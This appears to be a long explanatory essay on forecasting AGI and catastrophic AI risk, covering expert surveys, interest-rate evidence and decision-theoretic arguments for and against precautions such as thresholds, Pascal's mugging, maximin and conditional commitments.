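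Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. All 1,580 respondents had published at leading AI venues, and according to Alexander most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". About 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

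The wording covers extinction, but it also covers outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose control of their future, so the answers are not estimates of the chance that everyone dies.

The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported that 38 to 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. "Over half" in 2024 is higher than most of these figures but perhaps no higher than the top one, so researchers may have become only slightly more worried. The typical answer was lower than these shares suggest. For one version of the 2023 question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, which a minority of very high answers pulled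 up.

Researchers' forecast dates for human-level AI have moved closer. In 2023 they gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060. The 2024 results are subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which indicates that the dates moved closer again.

Researchers' forecasts haven't moved later as the date approached, the way Good's guess for an ultraintelligent machine did. When Müller and Bostrom polled experts more than a decade ago, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The 2023 respondents chose almost the same year for a harder test, because Müller and Bostrom had asked only about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

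### How far to trust the answers

Grace also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than their date for every task. But occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than a person could do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues say the later date also requires economic deployment, but under the definitions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents were supposed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Perhaps people think of benchmarks when they read "tasks" and of their own job when they read "occupations". Whatever the reason, at least one of the two dates isn't a considered forecast.

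Smaller changes in how a question is worded also matter. Grace asked some people how likely a milestone was by a given year, and others in which year its chance would reach a given level. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years. Analysts then have to turn each person's three answers into a smooth curve and combine thousands of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment, so even the 2047 estimate depends partly on the analysts' choices.

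Critics more often object that only 15 percent of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. Selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI extinction at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question, asked before the talks began, was 50.5 percent.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. It went to about 20,000 people, everyone her team could find from six leading venues. A response rate of 15 percent is fairly normal for a survey this large, and a similar one by other researchers got 4 percent. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates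 were less likely to respond, but those who did expected human-level AI sooner and saw more danger, so their lower response rate probably made the results less alarming.

Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5 percent. People that uninterested in the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote it. But this also means that many of the experts had barely considered the question, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't teach anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction. Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

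The survey does support that more modest conclusion. It also counts against the hype explanation, since a professor with no shares to sell gains little from saying in an anonymous survey that AI might end in disaster. Academics also have a stake in AI, because they chose careers in it and compete for grants, but their motives to exaggerate are much weaker than a founder's.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. That could be because the company researchers had seen better models, or because people who expect explosive growth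 go to work for AI companies. More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

### Whether current methods are enough

The survey skeptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. The society published it in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked in academia and 19 percent in companies. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

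This result contradicts the developers who rely on scaling laws. But the question was only about current approaches, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within ten years.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that 24 expert contributors to the report it covers saw in AI systems. The systems struggled to plan far ahead, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. The criticism of planning is now the least accurate of the three, since by METR's measure AI can finish far longer tasks than it could when the survey came out.

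This doesn't prove the 76 percent wrong, because the best models still fall short of AGI by most definitions. Developers also went beyond making the old models larger by training models intensively on problems with checkable answers and building systems in which many agents work together. Whether this counts as scaling a current approach or inventing a new one is partly subjective, so the two sides may never agree on who was right. But anyone who took the respondents' skepticism to mean that progress was about to stall would have predicted the following 20 months poorly.

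### The gap between experts and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament where superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad, now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 97 researchers at policy think tanks and only 57 people from industry, about a fifth of the total. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public on the same questions.

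The typical expert on the panel expected much less from AI than the heads of the leading companies did, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A widely repeated figure from the panel, 23 percent, is the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported it as the chance the average expert gave to that scenario by 2030, but corrected the wording after a reader pointed out the error, according to a comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

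The difference matters because experts with different forecasts can give the same answer. Suppose one expert sees a 23 percent chance of progress so rapid that every panelist would call it rapid. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 percent of the panelists to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23 percent, though the second sees no chance of rapid progress.

Later waves have made the panel more useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), panelists answered a question from the first wave again. Changes in the same people's views are more informative than differences between two samples. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, in which panelists estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, both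 from any cause and directly from AI. Such a catastrophe is easier to define than "severe disempowerment", but it excludes a future in which people survive without any control, so the answers are not directly comparable with Grace's.

Although experts expect less than company leaders, the recent record suggests that the experts were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that whatever a leader promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

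This finding is convenient for Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he also marks his own forecasts as too slow. The test covers only eighteen months and mostly concerns particular abilities rather than AGI or disaster. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the experts' dates as a neutral standard for judging company leaders' forecasts.

The general public's expectations differ from the developers' more than the experts' do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 91 percent of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, but only 5 percent of American workers thought so about theirs.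 The second gap may partly reflect differences between the jobs, since AI is much better at programming than at nursing or repairing roofs. As for the first gap, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the next month. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but many people would consider the proof a discovery of the same rank, and by that standard what the staff expected happened years before 2030.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

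Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, but they disagree enormously about its dangers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun. People who give such estimates don't all define catastrophe the same way, but that can hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

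Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, worked at Google for a decade. He resigned in 2023 to warn that AI, his life's work, might destroy humanity, so salesmanship is an unlikely motive. Alexander counts him among the experts with no tie to a major AI company, which has been true only since he resigned. His estimates are imprecise, though, and Alexander quotes him elsewhere as saying "between 10% and 50%".

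Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. He has no AI product to sell, but his nonprofit depends on donors who share his concern, which could make it harder for him to say so publicly if he stopped worrying.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence. He now runs an AI company that pursues a different approach, so he has a commercial reason to dismiss his rivals' methods and to oppose strict regulation. But having a stake in the debate doesn't make either LeCun or Amodei wrong.

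Of the three laureates, the one with the greatest commercial interest is the least worried. The other two are worried, but a two-to-one split doesn't settle the matter. Their disagreement shows that people can know all the relevant computer science and still differ about what machines will be able to do, how much power they will get and how well people will respond. Paul Christiano, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

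### What interest rates should reveal

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore proposed using long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to gauge what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and would rather borrow against their future wealth. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for that time either. If enough investors expected either outcome, they would save less or borrow more, which would raise real interest rates.

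A standard formula in economics makes this more exact:

r ≈ ρ + θg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, growth is 2 percent and p is zero, the interest rate is 3 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent. With somewhat different assumptions, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives a rate of about 35 percent for the same growth.

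Expecting AI to bring either wealth or extinction would raise interest rates, so the test can detect a belief in transformative AI without anyone having to decide whether AI will be safe. But a rise in rates wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

Skeptics have cited low real interest rates as evidence that AGI is not near. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that on 10 May 2023 the real interest rate was 1.2 percent for one year and 1.6 percent for 30 years. It calls the one-year rate "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years".

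That is too strong, because low rates rule out only a confident belief in AGI. Consider a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At an interest rate of 3 percent, it is worth about 41 cents today. If growth were certain to jump to 30 percent after 20 years, the bond would be worth only about 2.5 cents, since a dollar would mean so little to people that rich. An investor who sees a 20 percent chance of the jump averages the two values:

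0.8 × 0.407 + 0.2 × 0.025 ≈ $0.33

That price corresponds to an interest rate of about 3.7 percent, only 0.7 points above normal. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30 percent after 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The risk of extinction has a similar effect, because nobody would be left to collect the dollar. If investors shared the researchers' median estimate of 5 percent and expected any disaster within the 30 years, the rate would rise by about 0.2 points. Government deficits, central banks and aging populations move rates by more than that. Even if investors took AI very seriously, the effect on bond rates might therefore not be visible.

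Bonds are a better test of short timelines. If investors saw an even chance of the same jump in growth within two years, the real rate on a ten-year bond would rise from 3 percent to about 9, an obvious increase. Bond rates can therefore help show whether investors believe the boldest forecasts of explosive growth, but they are very little help in showing whether investors see a one-in-five chance of it decades away.

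### How bonds react to new models

Economists can also study how interest rates change when a developer releases a new model. Many other things affect the level of rates, but slow ones such as population aging are less likely to explain a sudden change around several releases. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied releases of mostly proprietary models in 2025 and found that American bond yields fell around them. By the formula above, this means investors had come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction.

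The fall in yields after model releases is odd if new models bring AGI closer. One explanation is that prices already reflect what investors expect, so yields can fall after an impressive release if investors had expected a better one. Another is that people who fear losing their jobs save more, which lowers interest rates.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also examined releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. The pattern was similar for ordinary government bonds, corporate bonds and inflation-protected bonds, so changing fears of inflation probably don't explain it. Investors may think that open models spread the gains widely while closed ones concentrate them, but yields alone can't confirm this. Björkegren concludes that the total effect of AI releases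 on yields may be smaller than the earlier study suggested. There have been so few major releases that a few days of unrelated economic news could change the result.

The formula behind the interest-rate argument assumes that people who buy bonds will share in the growth. This is a problem for the whole argument, because a few owners of AI companies might take nearly all the gains. Other savers would then have no reason to expect to be richer, and might save more to protect themselves. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* models a related possibility, in which a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. People compete to build up wealth before then, so interest rates depend on that competition as well as on expected growth.

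Share prices are even harder to interpret. AGI could make one company very profitable and ruin another, and a government might seize the profits. Investors can also pay high prices for a chipmaker's shares because they expect strong sales of ordinary AI products.

Investors who disagree with the bond market can profit by betting against long-term bonds, which should make prices more accurate. But they might have to hold the bet for many years, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Someone who expected extinction could still borrow cheaply and spend the money now, though few people can borrow enough for this to affect interest rates. Investors may also not have thought much about AGI. The low rates of 2023 came before most of the progress that surprised superforecasters and AI researchers, and there is little reason to think bond traders foresaw it any better.

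## How to decide when success is uncertain

Researchers, forecasters and investors can't settle how likely developers are to build AGI, so governments have to decide what to do without knowing. Physicists in New York faced a similar problem in early 1939. German chemists had just split uranium, and Leo Szilard realized that the splitting atoms probably released the neutrons needed for the chain reaction he had conceived, which might lead to bombs. He asked Enrico Fermi to keep the idea secret, sending the request through Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University.

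In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia, he would get excited about it.

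Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking "all the necessary precautions". Szilard gave this account years later, and it reflects well on him. People who warn about AI still tell the story, for example in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*.

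Rabi was right that the size of a danger matters as well as its probability. But a patient with pneumonia also has to ask whether the treatment works and what its side effects are, and Rabi's reply leaves out both questions.

### A threshold for acting

A simple formula can include all of these considerations. Let p be the probability that developers succeed, and L the loss if there is a catastrophe. If developers succeed, a precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by d, but it also reduces the benefits by b, perhaps by delaying useful products. The precaution uses resources worth c whether or not they succeed.

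The precaution prevents the loss L with probability p × d. It costs c for certain and b with probability p. So it is worth taking if

pdL > c + pb, or equivalently p(dL − b) > c

If dL is larger than b, dividing both sides by (dL − b) gives the lowest probability of success that justifies the precaution. The table uses L = 100 and c = 0.1, so a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the fixed cost.

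| Cut in catastrophe risk (d) | Benefit forgone (b) | Precaution pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.02 | 3 | No value is enough |
| 0.002 | 0 | 50% |

Someone who gives the developers a 10 percent chance of success and someone who gives them 90 percent should both take the precaution in the first two rows and refuse it in the third. Their disagreement changes the decision only in the last row. Two people who both put p at 20 percent will disagree about the precaution if one thinks it removes two percentage points of risk and the other thinks it removes 0.2.

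The risk of catastrophe after success affects the result by limiting d, since no precaution can remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts that risk at 1 percent can't set d above 0.01, however good the precaution.

Fermi and Szilard's dispute soon became one about d. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, saw the neutrons, and Fermi found them in a separate experiment. Fermi and Szilard now agreed about the neutrons but still argued over whether to publish. After Frédéric Joliot's group in France published the same discovery, Fermi said that keeping quiet no longer made sense. Szilard thought that if the Americans held out, Joliot would have to join them, because they would know his results and he wouldn't know theirs. Columbia's head of physics decided to publish.

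Much of the argument over AI policy is similar. When Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a ban on superintelligence could last, they are saying that d is small. When Pachocki argues that the world needs smarter models to defend itself against other AI, he is saying that b is large. Neither objection depends on how likely developers are to succeed.

A ban changes p itself, so it also needs a slightly different formula. Suppose success would carry a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, and would otherwise bring a gain of G. Preventing success avoids an expected loss of 10 but gives up an expected gain of 0.9G, so even a ban with no other drawbacks would be worthwhile only if G were below about 11. Anyone who supports a ban therefore has to judge how good successful AI would be as well as how dangerous.

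### What a precaution might be worth

A government needs numerical values for the formula's variables before it can use the formula. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate them for the United States. He assumes that developers will build advanced AI. In his model, the ratio of safety spending to all other consumption should equal the effectiveness of that spending, times the risk, times the value of the lives at stake.

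Jones first uses deliberately low figures. He assumes that spending 1 percent more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, and that the risk of extinction is 1 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. This gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

which means spending about 1.8 percent of national income. His full model, with less cautious assumptions, recommends 15.8 percent a year for ten years, even though it counts only people who are alive now. As a comparison, he notes that Americans gave up about 4 percent of their national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

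These results depend heavily on how effectively spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes that money could remove at most half the risk, and that spending an entire year's national income would remove a quarter of it. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the optimal amount in his model would be zero. He therefore ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal amount averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations.

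He also reports from his earlier work that if AI would reduce deaths, for example by curing diseases, it could be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it. In that case, a precaution that delays AI also delays saving those lives, so b can be large even for someone who cares only about safety.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that these measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value they cite, those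 lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for the ten-year delay.

On these figures, the measures would break even if they lowered the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. But Shulman and Thornley don't derive their estimate of a 0.1-point reduction. They ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that represent all the ways ours might be, and say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They also set aside at most $10 billion of the money for AI, so the total is weak evidence of whether the AI measures would pay for themselves.

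### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a probability by a loss causes trouble if the loss can be as large as anyone likes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. His victim is Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who argued that people should bet on God because the reward would be infinite. The mugger says that he has magical powers and will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that this will happen, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The expected reward is

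1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days

Pascal can't find a flaw in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet. Assigning a lower probability wouldn't have helped him, because the mugger could have promised more days. Bostrom credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Amodei in 2013, with naming the problem.

AI risk can't be dismissed as another mugging if the probability is several percent, because the case for precaution then doesn't depend on an astronomical loss. In the first row of the table, a 5 percent chance of success was enough to justify a precaution when the catastrophe was only a thousand times as bad as the cost.

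Dangers with a probability of several percent are also common enough that people who ignore them will regret it. Someone who faces fifty independent dangers, each with a 5 percent chance, has a 92 percent chance of meeting at least one. But Pascal could hand over a wallet every day of his life and have almost no chance of ever being rewarded. He also has no more reason to believe the mugger than to believe that another stranger will reward him for refusing. With AI, at least some evidence points one way, since the developers exist and their models keep improving.

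The probability that matters for a precaution is p × d, the chance that it prevents a catastrophe, which is smaller than p. If p is 5 percent and d is 0.02, that chance is one in a thousand. Everyday precautions involve chances this small. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years is also about one in a thousand, and the chance that a seat belt will prevent that death is smaller still.

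One person's contribution has a much smaller chance of mattering than everyone's efforts combined. The EA Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such causes to voting. One vote almost never decides an election, but few people would call voting a Pascal's mugging. The comparison is fair if everyone's efforts together have a reasonable chance of success. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub persuades his victim to buy him a pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action could affect it. A high probability that developers will build AGI wouldn't strengthen his argument, because buying the pint would still almost certainly make no difference.

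### Counting people who don't exist yet

Some arguments about extinction do rely on enormous potential losses. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such calculations exaggerate the benefit. Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years, which is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, the risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 percent, so achieving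 Bostrom's reduction would mean making the world about a hundred thousand times safer.

Thorstad's second criticism is that preventing one disaster leaves people exposed to all the others. If the risk of extinction stays at r per century, the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is

(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 percent per century this is only 4 centuries, and at 1 percent it is 99. Other researchers had estimated that, on one set of assumptions, a $250 billion biosecurity program would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life it saved. With the correction and a background risk of 20 percent, Thorstad gets $50 to $200. If the program lowers the risk only in this century, he gets $250 to $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. He adds that human populations may shrink, leaving fewer future people to save.

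Oddly, this means that the more dangerous people who warn about extinction expect the world to remain, the less value they should see in preventing any one disaster. They can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger is temporary, a possibility Thorstad mostly sets aside.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies to Thorstad by supposing a 10 percent chance that humanity can ever become almost perfectly safe, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, and a 10 percent chance that it would survive until then. Thorstad's corrections would then make preventing extinction only a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10^52 people.

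The arithmetic is correct, but a commenter on the post pointed out that the argument now assumes a powerful technology could remove nearly all other risks. People who doubt superintelligence won't accept that assumption. The reply also returns to the mugger's method, since a larger guess about the future can outweigh any correction. If no plausible correction could change the conclusion, it doesn't depend much on evidence.

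Shulman and Thornley avoid most of this dispute because they count deaths in the near future and find that about 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive today. They also think a democracy should not rely on an argument from future people, because it could justify cutting pensions to build sealed underground colonies for a minuscule reduction in risk. Voters would reject that, but they might accept spending that mostly protects themselves.

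### When nobody trusts the numbers

All these calculations need probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use them for extinction by AI. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves estimates based on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

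Estimates of the risk therefore vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about the Mathematical Olympiad, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a fairly worried expert's estimate was at least a hundred times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

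A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would exaggerate a one in a million risk ten thousandfold. But because such events almost never happen, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

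This argument is strong against precise estimates of extinction but weaker against estimates of p, because forecasts of developers' progress can be checked within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. They discuss a forecasting site where participants gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. If they believed that forecast, they write, they would agree that the safe arrival of AGI should be a global priority. They don't believe it, because the question was only about whether machines could pass certain graduate exams.

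They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, which fits the resilience they recommend elsewhere. Better computer security is an example. Its ordinary benefits make c zero or less in the threshold formula, so if it also delays nothing useful, it is worth having at any value of p. They reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think a government should be able to justify limits on people's freedom to those who doubt the danger.

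One reader replied that uncertainty also applies to arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. The reader also suggested that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. That seems right, because a government that adopts only measures nobody could regret is acting as though the risk were close to zero, when it has no better evidence for that than for 20 percent.

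Another option is to give a range that shows how much is unknown. Andrew Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University, illustrates this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) with a six-sided die. Three sides are visible, one with a star and two blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The die has at least one star and could have up to four, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, and 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. Someone who considered only the visible sides might estimate 1/3, but that single number would leave out the uncertainty about the unseen sides.

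Someone who will bet only if the chance of a star is above 10 percent doesn't need to see the hidden sides, because even the lowest possible chance is high enough, but they would need to see them if their threshold were 50 percent. Similarly, if an AI precaution is worthwhile when p is above 5 percent, people can agree to it while disagreeing enormously about p, as long as they all put it above 5 percent. If the threshold is 50 percent, their ignorance of p matters a great deal.

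One can also use Lohn's method to discount a source one doesn't trust. Suppose an expert assigns 20 percent to a catastrophe and 80 percent to no catastrophe, but the listener considers the expert only 30 percent reliable. The listener should then assign 6 percent to a catastrophe, 24 percent to no catastrophe and 70 percent to "unknown". A listener who distrusts a developer's prediction of AGI should likewise move most of the prediction's weight to "unknown".

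### Rules that don't need probabilities

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under this kind of uncertainty. Under the mild form that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out waiting for proof, but someone must still compare costs and benefits to decide whether a measure is cost-effective.

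A stronger form of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. It would prohibit developers from building superintelligence, but it could also prohibit a government from stopping them. If the government stopped them, people might lack the AI they need to stop a pandemic, or an authoritarian state might build superintelligence first. To choose between these options, the principle's supporters have to judge which catastrophe is more credible, which requires the probability estimates they wanted to avoid.

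Szilard's precautions created a similar problem by helping to bring about the danger he feared. Worried that Germany would build a bomb, he drafted a letter in the summer of 1939 for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt, who then appointed a committee on uranium. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) describes how Szilard and Fermi worked together on whether a chain reaction was feasible and then on the first nuclear reactor.

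Under maximin, a more exact rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives the losses for the precaution in the second row of the earlier example, with c = 0.1 and b = 0.5.

| What happens | Loss without the precaution | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fail | 0 | 0.1 |
| They succeed safely either way | 0 | 0.6 |
| They succeed, and the precaution prevents a catastrophe | 100 | 0.6 |
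| They succeed, and a catastrophe happens anyway | 100 | 100.6 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst loss is 100.6 with the precaution and 100 without it. If the last row were left out, maximin would favor the precaution. Although the rule is meant for cautious people, it rejects any precaution that adds any loss of its own and might not work, which describes nearly all precautions.

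Minimax regret handles this better. Regret is the loss someone suffers minus the smallest loss they could have had, given what happened. The greatest possible regret is 99.4 without the precaution, in the third row, and 0.6 with it. Under this rule, one chooses the option with the smaller figure, which is the precaution.

Minimax regret is too permissive because it ignores how likely each row is. It favors any precaution that could conceivably prevent the catastrophe and costs less than half as much as the catastrophe would. That includes the precaution with b = 3, which the threshold formula rejects even if success is certain, and a precaution that works once in a billion times. Minimax regret is a reasonable way to choose between a few serious proposals, but only after someone has decided which proposals are serious.

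### Acting now or waiting for a sign

A government can also promise now to act later, if AI reaches a stated level of ability. This avoids paying the full cost of the precaution if the developers fail. Suppose watching for the sign costs m, and the sign appears only if they are about to succeed. The promise is then worth making if

p(dL − b − c) > m

With L = 100, d = 0.02, b = 0, c = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the threshold falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. So someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely could oppose an immediate precaution but still support a conditional one.

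But a precaution that starts late may do less good, because safety research takes time and the dangerous systems may already be in use. The table shows the expected gain from acting now and from the conditional promise, first if starting late leaves d unchanged and then if it halves d.

| Chance of success | Act now | Promise, if late is as good | Promise, if late is half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
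| 2% | −0.060 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.370 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0.440 |

If starting late halves the effect, acting now is better if success is more than about 8 percent likely. Conditional promises therefore work best for precautions that can start quickly, such as a rule against releasing a model that fails a safety test, and worst for research that might take twenty years.

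The calculation also assumes that everyone will recognize the sign and keep the promise. The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI shows how hard it is to agree on a sign, and Amodei didn't name one when he promised that Anthropic would stop. A company can easily make such a promise while the sign is far away, but when the sign appears, it will probably have a valuable new product and good reasons to argue that the test was wrong. A useful commitment needs a measurement that can't easily be disputed, someone other than the developer to make it, and a penalty for carrying on.

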